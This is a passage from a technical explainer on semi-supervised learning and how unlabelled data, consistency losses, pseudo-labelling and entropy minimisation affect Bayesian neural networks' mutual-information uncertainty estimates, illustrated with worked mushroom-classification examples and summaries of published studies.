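The second line integrates over $\mu$, which turns the second bracket into a constant. The result doesn't contain $U$. Seeger (2009) gives this proof in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods* and notes that even exact knowledge of the input distribution would make no difference.

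Mutual information depends only on the posterior, so it doesn't change for any input. In the two-weight mushroom model, for example, a million unlabeled photographs of mushrooms with only a ring would leave the variance for such mushrooms at 0.503.

The argument is about beliefs, so unlabelled data may still help with decisions. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, point out that when several classifiers fit the labels equally well, unlabelled inputs can help pick one with a low error rate. But if sampled networks agree more after semi-supervised training, either the model includes an extra assumption or the training wasn't Bayesian inference in the original model. This applies to consistency losses and pseudo-labels too, even when the assumption is unstated.

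### Modelling the inputs as well

A generative model describes how each class produces its inputs. It has a probability $\pi_y$ for each class and a distribution $p(x \mid y, \theta)$ of inputs within the class, and it predicts labels with Bayes' rule. An unlabelled input then has the likelihood

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \sum_y \pi_y\, p(x \mid y, \theta),$$

which depends on $\theta$, so the independence argument no longer applies. If the caps of poisonous and edible mushrooms have different typical widths, a histogram of unlabelled widths may show two peaks and reveal both typical values. It won't reveal which peak is the poisonous one.

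Seeger warns that the same parameters now have to fit both the inputs and the labels. Training may improve the fit to the inputs because that is easier, even if the fit to the labels gets worse. With ten labelled examples and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the labels hardly affect the result. One remedy is to give the labelled examples more weight and tune that weight on held-out labels. But the width of the posterior then depends on the weight as well as on the evidence, much as dropout's spread depends on the dropout rate.

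*Bayesian Semisupervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Gordon and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) combines a generative model with a Bayesian network for the labels. The generative part produces an input $x$ from a hidden code $z$, and the label network predicts $y$ from both. In a toy problem with 10,000 training points, only six of them labelled, an ordinary network trained only on the labelled points was 83.6% accurate. The combined model reached 99.2% with fixed weights in the label network and 99.7% with a distribution over those weights. The version with a distribution was also less certain far from the training data.

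An unlabelled input still provides no direct information about the label network's weights in this model, because the label probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Unlabelled points can help only indirectly, through their effect on the code or through the approximations used in training.

### Priors that depend on the inputs

The other way around the independence argument is to keep $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ and drop the independent prior. Seeger had already proposed this in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models* (2000). If the prior on $\theta$ depends on $\mu$, the unlabelled inputs change it to

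$$p(\theta \mid U) = \int p(\theta \mid \mu)\, p(\mu \mid U)\, d\mu .$$

This distribution can be much narrower than the original prior, but it can also be narrow around the wrong parameters. Seeger notes that such failures occur unexpectedly in practical problems as well as contrived ones.

Under the best-known assumption of this kind, the cluster assumption, two inputs probably have the same label if a path connects them through regions where inputs are common. The boundary between classes should therefore run through regions where inputs are rare.

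A threshold on a line shows how strong this assumption is. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label is negative below some boundary and positive above it, without noise. The label at 0 is negative, the label at 1 is positive, and every boundary in between is equally likely. The probability of a positive label at $x$ is then $x$. Each boundary fully determines the label, so the average entropy across boundaries is zero and the mutual information equals the predictive entropy. Both peak at $x = 0.5$, where they equal 0.693 nats.

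Now suppose that unlabelled inputs fill the stretches from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, with none in between. Under the cluster assumption, the boundary must lie in the gap.

| Input | Mutual information from the two labels alone | With the boundary confined to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The mutual information is now zero on every observed input, down from an average of 0.389 nats. It is still at its maximum in the middle of the gap, but a test set drawn from the same source has no inputs there, so every estimate on that test set would be zero. BALD would give every unlabelled example the same score, and if the assumption is true, labelling them would teach the model nothing more.

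But if the true boundary is at 0.2, the inputs between 0.2 and 0.3 are positive, and every sampled model predicts with certainty that they are negative. These inputs make up a sixth of those observed, and their estimated mutual information is zero. Without the cluster assumption, the estimate at 0.25 would have been 0.562 nats. Labels can't correct the mistake, because a positive label at 0.25 has probability zero under the model, and Bayes' rule is undefined for an observation with probability zero.

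Labels can correct a less rigid prior. If the prior leaves a 1% chance that the boundary lies in the two filled stretches, the mutual information at 0.25 is 0.027 nats, which is small but not zero. One positive label there is then enough to show that the boundary is below 0.25.

### Entropy minimisation as a prior

Neural networks don't have a single boundary that one can simply confine to a gap. Entropy minimisation is a softer version of the same idea. Grandvalet and Bengio describe it in a chapter called "Entropy Regularization" in the MIT Press book *Semi-Supervised Learning*. As a prior, it has the form

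$$p(\theta \mid U) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{u \in U} H\big[p(y \mid u, \theta)\big]\Big).$$

The penalty favours networks that make confident predictions on the unlabelled inputs. A network is usually uncertain near its decision boundary, so the penalty is low when few inputs lie there.

Suppose 600 unlabelled inputs are spread evenly over the two stretches, and each model's probability of a positive label now rises smoothly from 27% just below the boundary to 73% just above it, over a distance of 0.02. A boundary well inside one of the stretches gives a total entropy of about 33 nats, while one in the middle of the gap gives almost none. With $\lambda = 1$, the prior favours the gap by about $2 \times 10^{14}$ to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it favours the gap by only 27 to 1, but ten times as many unlabelled inputs would restore the larger ratio. How certain the model becomes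 therefore depends largely on $\lambda$, which the data don't determine.

The penalty rewards each network for being confident, whether or not the networks agree. If two networks confidently give a whole cluster opposite labels, both fully minimize the penalty, yet their mutual information on that cluster is close to its maximum.

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee et al., 2024) multiplies the prior by $\exp(-\phi^2 / 2\tau^2)$ for each unlabelled input, where $\phi$ is any loss that can be computed without labels and $\tau$ sets how strictly the prior enforces it. The paper applies this method to physical laws, clinical rules and fairness. Setting $\phi$ to the square root of the entropy would give entropy minimisation, with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau^2)$.

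*Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation* (Ganev and Aitchison, 2020) gives a reason to expect confident predictions. People who assemble image datasets tend to leave out ambiguous images. In the paper's model, $S$ annotators label each image, and it gets a label only if they all agree, which happens with probability $\sum_y p(y \mid x, \theta)^S$. With two annotators, this is 0.5 for a 50/50 image and 0.82 for a 90/10 one, so agreement alone is evidence that an image's label is clear. With one annotator, the sum is always 1, and the independence argument applies again.

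They tested this on generated data with 100 labelled points and up to 1,600 unlabelled ones, using a form of Markov chain sampling. Unlabelled points did not help when $S = 1$, but improved the predictions for every larger $S$. This justifies entropy minimisation for carefully selected images, but not for unselected ones.

### When only the names are missing

Unlabelled data can also reveal the groups completely and leave only their names uncertain. Suppose mushrooms fall into two known clusters, one mostly poisonous and the other mostly edible, but we don't know which is which. Each mushroom's label has a 90% chance of matching its cluster's name. The two ways of naming the clusters are equally likely at first, and all the labels we collect support the same one.

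| Agreeing labels | Chance that the names are the other way round | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.002 |

Each row applies to every mushroom in both clusters, because a label from either cluster is equally informative about the names. The estimate therefore starts high and is the same for every mushroom, and three labels bring it close to zero everywhere. This drop is expected, because there was only one fact to learn and the model has almost learned it.

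This example and the threshold both assume exact Bayesian inference. They show that a flat estimate can be correct, but not that a particular neural network's flat estimate is correct.

If the clusters are unrelated to toxicity, the same model still becomes certain. Suppose half of the mushrooms in each cluster are poisonous. Each label then multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of one naming or the other, at random. These random steps don't cancel out exactly, so one naming usually ends up far more probable. After 100 labels, there is a 76% chance that the mutual information is below 0.0003 nats, although neither naming is right. The model assigns 90% probability to its predictions, but only half of them are correct. Its error rate on labelled examples would reveal this problem, which its mutual information doesn't show.

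The model can also fail in a subtler way, even when its error rate is as expected. Perhaps the 10% of mushrooms in the edible cluster that are poisonous all have dark gills. The model treats these exceptions as random noise, so it reports the same 0.325 nats of average entropy and 0.002 nats of mutual information for a dark-gilled mushroom as for any other in the cluster. A few labels for dark-gilled mushrooms would show that they are poisonous, so most of the uncertainty that the model reports as aleatoric is epistemic.

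### Learning a prior from unlabelled images

A useful prior that depends on the inputs is hard to write down for photographs. Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks*, learn one by self-supervised training, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. They number the images in an unlabelled batch, make two altered copies of each (by cropping it or changing its colours, for example), and label both copies with the original's number. An encoder, which includes every layer except the last, learns features from which a linear layer can predict these numbers, so it gives similar features to copies of the same image and different features to different images.

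They then fix the encoder, put a Gaussian prior on a new last layer, and use the real labels to compute a Laplace approximation for that layer. Even before they use any real labels, the fixed encoder and the prior on the last layer define a prior over predictions.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether this prior is sensible by measuring how likely it is to give two images the same label. The probability should be highest for an image and its altered copy, lower for two images of the same class, and lowest for images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the learned prior put randomly chosen pairs in this order 68% of the time, compared with 26% for a standard Gaussian prior and 17% for guessing. They acknowledge that they designed the test to detect what the training is meant to produce. The prior also improved prediction when labels were scarce. With 50 labels, its average log loss was 1.05,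 compared with 2.26 for a last-layer Laplace network without the pretraining.

This approach assumes that the alterations don't change the label. If two species differ only in colour, training on recoloured photographs teaches the encoder to ignore the colour needed to tell them apart. The sampled models would then all share the mistake, because a last-layer Laplace approximation varies only the last layer and keeps the same encoder.

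Sharma and colleagues also describe a fully Bayesian version with a distribution over encoders, but they mainly use a single encoder because it is more practical. Another drawback of the Bayesian version is that one can generate any number of artificial tasks from the same photographs. If each task counted as new evidence, the distribution could become arbitrarily narrow without any new photographs.

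### How fast unlabelled data help

Theorists usually study how quickly the excess error, the error above the lowest achievable, falls as the number of labels grows. A minimax rate describes the best algorithm's performance on the hardest problem in a given class.

Without an assumption linking inputs to labels, unlabelled data don't improve the minimax rate. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) proves that there are always problems on which a semi-supervised learner has no advantage over a suitable learner that ignores the unlabelled data. *Relatively Smart* (2026) also describes no worst-case gain in general, but sometimes drastic gains for particular input distributions.

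Göpfert and colleagues show that improving the rate also requires the number of unlabelled examples to grow faster than the number of labels. A learner can ignore the labels of some examples, so 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples can't be more useful than 1,100 labelled ones. If the minimax error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ labels, then ten unlabelled examples per label can reduce it by a factor of at most about 3.3, however large $n$ becomes.

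Göpfert and colleagues also construct a problem in which the rate does improve, from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/n$ with $n^2$ unlabelled examples. The problem has only two possible inputs, and each one's probability of being positive equals its frequency. One can therefore find the best classifier by counting inputs, without using any labels. The researchers call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

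Zhu (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, connects the rate directly to mutual information. He proves that the excess log loss is at most the mutual information between the next label and the parameters, given all the data so far and evaluated at the true parameters. In one of his examples, the way inputs are distributed within each of two classes is known, and only the share of each class is unknown. If the classes are equally common and their distributions overlap in a particular way, his formula gives a bound of about

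$$\frac{1}{3n + m}$$

nats for $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled examples. One label is worth three unlabelled examples. With 100 labels the bound is 0.0033 nats, and 300 unlabelled examples halve it, as 100 more labels would.

Zhu's theorem requires the unlabelled inputs to carry some information about every parameter. In an ordinary neural classifier they carry none, by the independence argument. The theorem also covers only continuous parameters, so it does not apply to the names of clusters, which are discrete.

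Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, study two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, one per class, with centres at a distance $s$ on opposite sides of the origin. Given enough data, the minimax excess error is proportional to

$$e^{-s^2/2}\,\frac{d}{s\,n + s^3\,m}.$$

Apart from constant factors, one label is worth $1/s^2$ unlabelled examples. That is four when $s = 0.5$, but 100 when $s = 0.1$ and the clouds almost coincide. One simple method learns from the labels alone. Another finds the dividing line from the unlabelled data and uses the labels only to name its two sides. No algorithm has a better rate than the better of these two methods. Țifrea and colleagues still found that combining them reduced the error on real data, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem ignores constant factors.

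Naming the sides takes very few labels. In the mushroom example, the majority label gives the wrong naming 10% of the time with one label, 2.8% with three and 0.9% with five, so the error falls exponentially. Castelli and Cover proved a similar result in the 1990s for unlabelled data that identify the distribution of each class exactly. Seeger considers that condition unrealistic, because real classes don't exactly match the shapes that a model gives them. In a survey, Mey and Loog likewise call the cluster assumption very strong because it makes exponentially fast learning possible. According to *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026), Rigollet showed in 2007 that unlabelled data can't reduce the error outside the clusters, where the assumption doesn't apply.

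A narrow posterior is useful only if it is concentrated near the truth. *Unlabeled Data Help in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) proves that the posterior narrows around the truth at a nearly optimal rate when the inputs lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface and the prior uses enough unlabelled data. The method links similar inputs in a graph and favours functions that change little along the links.

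Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, applies a similar analysis to altered copies of images. Two images have a strong link if both are likely to be altered copies of the same original. With $n$ labels, the expected classification error is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + R,$$

where $R$ measures the strength of the links between images with different labels. It is zero if no alteration ever changes a label. The constant $C$ grows with the number of separate groups in the graph, since a label can spread only within its own group.

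The $1/n$ rate requires groups of similar size; otherwise it can slow to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Oberman also found in a controlled experiment that the classification error kept falling with more labels even when $R$ was above zero, so $R$ is not a strict lower bound on the error. The bound covers only the unlabelled images that were in the graph during training, so it gives no guarantee for new photographs, whether of a familiar mushroom species or a new one.

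## What do semi-supervised training losses do to disagreement?

Most semi-supervised methods for neural networks build the extra assumption into a loss on the unlabelled examples, rather than writing down a prior that depends on the inputs. Some of these losses make sampled models agree, while others allow disagreement or even increase it. The effect depends mostly on whether the models train towards the same targets.

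### Consistency between dropout passes

A consistency loss penalises a network for changing its prediction when its input or its own units change at random. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) proposed an early version, which runs each training image through the network several times, with random dropout and random alterations, and minimises the differences between the predictions. This loss needs no labels. A widely used form called the Π-model adds the squared difference between the predictions from two passes, times a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss on labelled examples.

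Suppose the input stays the same and only the dropped units change. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the class probabilities from two independent passes. They have the same mean, so the expected squared difference for each class is the sum of two equal variances:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p - p'\|^2 = 2\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}[p_k].$$

*Smooth Neighbors on Teacher Graphs for Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) derives this identity for the Π-model. Żołna, Arpit and colleagues prove the same result for a network's outputs before the softmax in *Fraternal Dropout* (2017).

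Mutual information is approximately a sum of the same variances, each divided by $2\mu_k$, so minimizing the loss directly reduces the disagreement that the dropout estimate measures. For example, suppose half of the passes give a mushroom a 0.7 probability of being poisonous and half give it 0.4. The expected loss is 0.09 and the mutual information is 0.046 nats. If training halves the gap, moving the probabilities to 0.625 and 0.475, the loss falls to 0.0225 and the mutual information to 0.011 nats.

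The match isn't exact, because the squared loss doesn't divide by the mean. Some methods use the KL divergence instead. Its expected value over two independent passes is the pairwise divergence, which is never smaller than the mutual information, so if the loss is zero, the mutual-information estimate must be zero too.

Many implementations treat one of the two predictions as a fixed target and send gradients only through the other. Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021) write the Π-model this way in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization*. Fixing the target halves the average gradient of the squared loss over the dropout masks but doesn't change its direction, so training still reduces the variance.

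A network can also reach zero consistency loss without learning anything, by giving every mushroom the same prediction. The loss on labelled examples is supposed to prevent this, but according to Żołna and colleagues, the Π-model's developers found that training could still get stuck in such a solution if the consistency loss had too much weight early on. The usual remedy is to increase $\lambda$ gradually.

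### What changes when the input is altered

In practice the two passes usually see different copies of the input, for example two crops of one photograph. If both alterations come from the same distribution, the identity still holds, but the variance now has two sources. Write $a$ for the alteration and $m$ for the dropout mask:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p - p'\|^2 = 2\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}_m[p_k \mid a]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_a\big[\mathbb{E}_m[p_k \mid a]\big] \Big).$$

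The first term is dropout disagreement on a given copy, and the second is the network's sensitivity to the alteration. The mutual-information estimate for an unaltered photograph involves only dropout disagreement. Suppose recolouring a photograph moves the average prediction between 0.6 and 0.8, a variance of 0.01, while dropout adds a variance of 0.0025 on each copy. Four fifths of the loss then comes from the recolouring, and training could remove all of that without changing the dropout estimate. If training alters the inputs but uses no dropout, the loss does not act directly on dropout disagreement, though the disagreement may still shrink as the decision boundary moves away from the data.

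Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018), in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, make the distinction precise for small random noise. Adding noise to the inputs penalises the squared derivatives of the predictions with respect to the inputs, while adding it to the weights penalises the derivatives with respect to the weights. These weight derivatives determine how much networks with slightly different weights disagree.

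Neither penalty acts on disagreement between networks that are far apart. Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, then compared each network with itself ten epochs (passes through the training data) earlier. The two versions predicted different labels for 7.1% of test images with the Π-model and 3.9% with ordinary supervised training. The consistency gradient stayed large until the end of training, so the weights kept changing by large amounts.

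This is good evidence that consistency training doesn't reduce every kind of disagreement. It is weaker evidence about mutual information, because a change in predicted probability from 51% to 49% counts as a different label but adds almost nothing to the estimate.

### Shared and separate targets

Pseudo-labelling replaces the missing label with a model's prediction. The effect on disagreement depends on where the label comes from. Suppose two separately trained models put the probability that a mushroom is poisonous at 0.7 and 0.4, and that training on a pseudo-label makes a model 95% confident in that label. The table gives the entropies and the mutual information in nats.

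| Training target | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.046 |
| One label from the average prediction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| The average prediction itself | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| Each model's own label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

The average prediction is 0.55, so the shared label is "poisonous". If both models train on this label, they move to 0.95 and the mutual-information estimate falls to zero, whether or not the mushroom is poisonous. If each model instead trains on its own label, model 1 moves towards "poisonous" and model 2 towards "edible", and the estimate rises more than tenfold. Neither change reflects new information about the mushroom. Semi-supervised training can therefore inflate the estimate as well as flatten it.

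Training on the unrounded average has a subtler effect. The total uncertainty stays at 0.688 nats, but all of it now counts as aleatoric.

Tirsgaard, Fredsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus*, train ensembles to predict the properties of molecules. Altered copies are hard to make in chemistry, because a small change to a molecule can change its properties drastically. So they train each member to fit the labelled molecules and to match the ensemble's average prediction on the unlabelled ones. If the loss on the unlabelled molecules is the KL divergence of each member's prediction from the average, then its mean over the members is exactly the mutual-information estimate.

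Tirsgaard and colleagues say that their method regulates diversity without eliminating it, because the members start from different weights and a coefficient controls the strength of the pull. But they report that it "effectively eliminated" the gap in performance between a single member and the ensemble. For squared error, that gap equals the variance of the members' predictions, averaged over the test data. If the gap is gone, the members have lost nearly all their disagreement on those data, however different their weights remain.

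The models had still learned something from the unlabelled molecules, since a single member trained this way beat a full ensemble trained only on labels in almost all cases. But their disagreement was no longer a guide to their remaining epistemic uncertainty.

Tirsgaard and colleagues also describe cross pseudo supervision, in which two networks each train on the other's labels. In the example, model 1 would train on "edible" and model 2 on "poisonous". If they kept those labels throughout, they would swap sides and end up at 0.05 and 0.95. If they instead updated the labels after every small step, model 2 would cross 0.5 first because it starts closer to it. Both models would then label the mushroom "poisonous" and converge.

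### FixMatch and averaged teachers

FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with altered inputs. The network predicts a label for a weakly altered copy of an image, such as a slightly shifted one. If its confidence passes a threshold, it is trained to give the same label to a strongly altered copy. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe this as combining consistency and uncertainty reduction.

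Monte Carlo dropout samples from one FixMatch network are all thinned copies of a network that trained on a single label per image, so they will tend to agree on that label. In an ensemble of separately trained FixMatch networks, each member makes its own labels, so the mutual-information estimates should move towards the extremes, close to zero where the members chose the same label and high where they chose different ones. Since the members learn from the same labelled examples, they will probably choose the same label for most images, including some that they all get wrong.

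The threshold also matters. With a threshold of 95%, neither model in the example would produce a pseudo-label for the mushroom, and their disagreement would last until training on other images changed their predictions.

Mean Teacher takes its targets from a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first network's:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t .$$

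With $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher averages roughly the last thousand versions of the first network, the student. If $q$ is the teacher's prediction for an input, the student's expected squared loss over its dropout masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p - q\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}[p_k] + \big\|\mathbb{E}[p] - q\big\|^2 .$$

The loss pulls the student's average prediction towards the teacher's and also makes the predictions from the student's dropout samples more similar to each other. Both effects are just as strong when the teacher is wrong. In an ensemble where every student has its own teacher, no term in the loss pulls the students towards each other.

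Do and colleagues extend this to variational inference. They draw weights from the approximate posterior and pull all the resulting predictions towards one target, taken from either the teacher or the posterior's mean weights. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this lowered Mean Teacher's classification error from 19.6% to 16.4%. But the unlabelled images enter the objective only through the consistency term, so how much they narrow the posterior depends on the weight the researchers give that term.

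### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs without using a target. In the example, it would push model 1 up from 0.7 and model 2 down from 0.4, as separate pseudo-labels do. This lowers the average entropy and raises the mutual information.

Dropout samples can't diverge as easily as ensemble members, because they share weights. An update that makes one sample more confident also changes the others. The easiest way to make them all confident may be to move the decision boundary away from the input, which makes them agree. The same penalty could therefore raise an ensemble's mutual-information estimate and lower a dropout estimate.

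Practitioners often combine an entropy penalty with a consistency loss. *Smooth Neighbors on Teacher Graphs* notes that virtual adversarial training, a strong consistency method, got its best results with an added entropy penalty. The consistency loss pushes down disagreement, and the entropy penalty pushes down the uncertainty of each prediction. If both succeed on an input, predictive entropy is also close to zero, so switching from mutual information to total uncertainty will not reveal a mistake.

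### Pretraining and frozen encoders

Semi-supervised training can also happen in two stages. Sharma and colleagues' method, for example, fits a new last layer (the prediction head) on a pretrained encoder. If the encoder stays frozen, disagreement can come only from the head, so the mutual information depends on an input only through its features.

Suppose pretraining gives every mushroom in a cluster the same feature vector of length 1, the head's weights have a Gaussian prior with variance 1, and the labels are numbers with Gaussian noise of variance 1. After $n$ labels from the cluster, the variance of the head's prediction is $1/(n+1)$ for every mushroom in it. Four labels reduce the variance to 0.2, even for a species in the cluster that has no labels. For a mushroom whose features are at right angles to the cluster's, the variance is still 1. The head's variance can therefore still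 be high for unfamiliar inputs when the encoder is frozen, provided the encoder gives them different features.

The sampling method can remove even that signal. With the usual classification loss and weight decay, a linear head has only one best setting of its weights. After enough training, an ensemble of such heads therefore agrees on every input, no matter how few labels there were. The same thing happened in the two-weight ensemble with weight decay. The Laplace approximation doesn't have this problem.

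The limitation can appear even when the encoder isn't frozen during training. Lüth and colleagues kept training their pretrained encoders on the labelled images, but they placed dropout only just before the prediction head, so every pass used the same features. *VCC-INFUSE* (2024) copies an image's features several times and applies dropout to the head alone. Its score is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high for an ambiguous image even if all the heads agree.

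### Filtering pseudo-labels by uncertainty

A model that trains on its own wrong pseudo-label can become more confident in the mistake. Many methods therefore use an uncertainty estimate to decide which pseudo-labels to trust, but training on pseudo-labels may change that estimate.

Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, start with BERT, a pretrained language model, and train it on 30 labelled texts per class. They then repeat the following steps:

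1. Draw a random sample of unlabelled texts and run each one through the model several times with dropout.
2. Compute each text's BALD score, and give it the label that most of the passes chose.
3. Select texts at random, favouring low scores and balancing the classes.
4. Continue training the same model on the selected texts, giving more weight to those whose predictions varied less between passes.

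They compared this with ordinary self-training, which selects texts uniformly, and with a version that favours high scores. The accuracies are averages over five datasets.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 labels per class only | 80.85% |
| Self-training, uniform selection | 87.34% |
| Favouring high BALD scores | 90.02% |
| Favouring low BALD scores | 91.00% |
| All labels | 93.73% |

The method clearly works, but the table is weaker evidence about the BALD score than it might seem. Favouring high scores and favouring low scores both beat uniform selection by much more than they differ from each other. Class balancing and weighting probably account for a good part of the gain. Without class balancing, the version that favours high scores drops to 88.27%.

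Training should also lower the score. The passes vote on one label and the model then trains on it, which is the shared-target case. Suppose a filter accepts any text with a score below 0.05 nats. A text whose passes split between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.046 and is accepted. If the vote is wrong and training moves every pass to 0.95, the text scores zero in the next round and the filter cannot reject it.

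Mukherjee and Awadallah's selection rule also depends on the size of the scores, because it picks texts with probability proportional to one minus the score. If two texts score 0.30 and 0.02 nats, the second is 1.4 times as likely to be selected. If training shrinks both scores a hundredfold, the second is only 1.003 times as likely, so selection becomes nearly uniform even though the ranking is unchanged. The weight given to a text, however, is proportional to $\log(1/\mathrm{Var})$, so it doubles when the variance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Texts on which training has produced agreement therefore count for more in the next round.

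Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Mukherjee and Awadallah plotted accuracy by round, but not the scores. Accuracy rose quickly and levelled off after 15 to 20 rounds. Some models got worse if training went on too long, so the researchers used labelled validation data to decide when to stop. An eroding filter could explain that decline, but so could mistaken pseudo-labels on their own.

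The same feedback can arise when several models vote. *Adapt, Agree, Aggregate* (2025) accepts more pseudo-labels as the models agree more, but it also describes the risk of a feedback loop in which models grow more confident in wrong predictions. If the models agree because they were trained on similar pseudo-labels, the rule will speed up the loop it is meant to control.

One way to protect the filter is to compute it before training on any pseudo-labels. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, adapt uncertainty-aware self-training to grading essays. They train a model on labelled essays only, use the standard deviation of its dropout predictions to discard uncertain pseudo-labels, and then train a new model on the rest. With 32 labelled essays, this and two other techniques together reached 91.2% of the performance that the base model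 achieves with about 1,000. However, a filter computed this early can't improve during later training, and it relies on a model that has seen very few labels.

Methods that recompute the filter during training don't have this protection. Pali, Schwaiger and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-supervised learning and integration of multi-sequence MR-images*, use an averaged teacher to outline the walls of neck arteries in scans. The student learns only from pixels where the teacher's predictive entropy over several dropout passes is below a threshold. The threshold rises during training from about 0.52 nats towards a maximum of 0.69 if the consistency weight rises to 1. Their network that separates artery from background has only two classes, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69, and by the end the filter would exclude almost nothing.

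Researchers also filter by different scores. *Certainty Driven Consistency Loss on Multi-Teacher Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) compares four, including mutual information and the variance of the predictions, while *RAUM-Net* (2025) uses variance alone. *Endo-SemiS* (2025), a method for endoscopic video, measures epistemic uncertainty by the average entropy of the passes, although the standard decomposition treats that term as aleatoric. The choice matters when passes are confident but contradict each other. Two passes that predict probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for a pixel have an average entropy of 0.199 nats, against 0.642 for passes that predict 0.7 and 0.4, so this filter would rank the pixel with the stronger disagreement as more certain.

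Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) don't use disagreement in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*. A small extra network assigns a variance to each pseudo-label, and a high variance reduces that pseudo-label's influence. They train this network to improve the main model's predictions on a separate batch of labelled examples after a step on the weighted pseudo-labels. Agreement between passes alone can't lower the variance, because the extra network is trained against real labels. But the variance measures how far to trust a pseudo-label, so it isn't a substitute for mutual information when choosing which examples an expert should label.

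## What do experiments with semi-supervised models show?

To test directly whether unlabelled data flatten the mutual-information estimate, one can compute it on the same inputs with and without semi-supervised training. There is little direct evidence, because the experiments closest to this comparison used other uncertainty scores or reported only how well the scores ranked the inputs. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from active-learning studies that test whether BALD still chooses useful inputs to label once a model has learned from unlabelled data. However, BALD can fail for reasons other than a flat estimate.

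### Scores for labelled and unlabelled images

Tirsgaard and colleagues' ensembles for molecules lost most of their disagreement, but those models predicted numbers and trained towards a shared target. The result may not apply to classifiers that each train on their own targets.

*Complementing Semi-Supervised Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (Kazemi, 2022) compared two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, one trained only on 4,000 labelled images and the other also trained on unlabelled ones. Histograms of an epistemic uncertainty score for labelled and unlabelled images differed clearly with the first classifier but nearly coincided with the second.

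This looks like flattening, but the score isn't mutual information. It comes from "orthogonal certificates", which are linear functions of an image's features. Training pushes their outputs towards zero on the training images and keeps the functions pointing in different directions. An image gets a high score if its features point in a direction that the training images' features don't.

Suppose every labelled mushroom has the features (1, 0), and a single certificate outputs the second number. The score is the square of that output, so the labelled mushrooms score 0 and an unlabelled one with the features (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.36. If the loss also covers the unlabelled mushroom, training can reduce its score to 0 by changing the encoder so that the mushroom's features become (1, 0), which requires no information about whether the mushroom is poisonous.

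Kazemi's loss does cover the unlabelled images, so the histograms should coincide if training succeeds. Minimising the score may still help the classifier learn. Without that part of the loss, accuracy fell only from 95.46% to 95.23% on CIFAR-10, but from 79.23% to 75.36% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The histograms don't show whether the images the classifier still got wrong had higher scores than the rest, or how mutual information would have behaved.

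### Driving scenes

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify every pixel of a driving scene as road, car, vegetation and so on. The labelled images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets. The unlabelled ones came from London, the New Forest (a rural part of southern England) and the Scottish Highlands, which look progressively less like Cityscapes. They then tested whether various uncertainty scores could separate correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones in each region.

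The method's own score depends on how close a pixel's features are to the average features of the nearest class. During training, the network classifies the pixels in two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The method sets a threshold on the score so that the share of "certain" pixels equals the share given the same class in both copies. It then trains for consistency only on the certain pixels, so the network can remain uncertain about the others.

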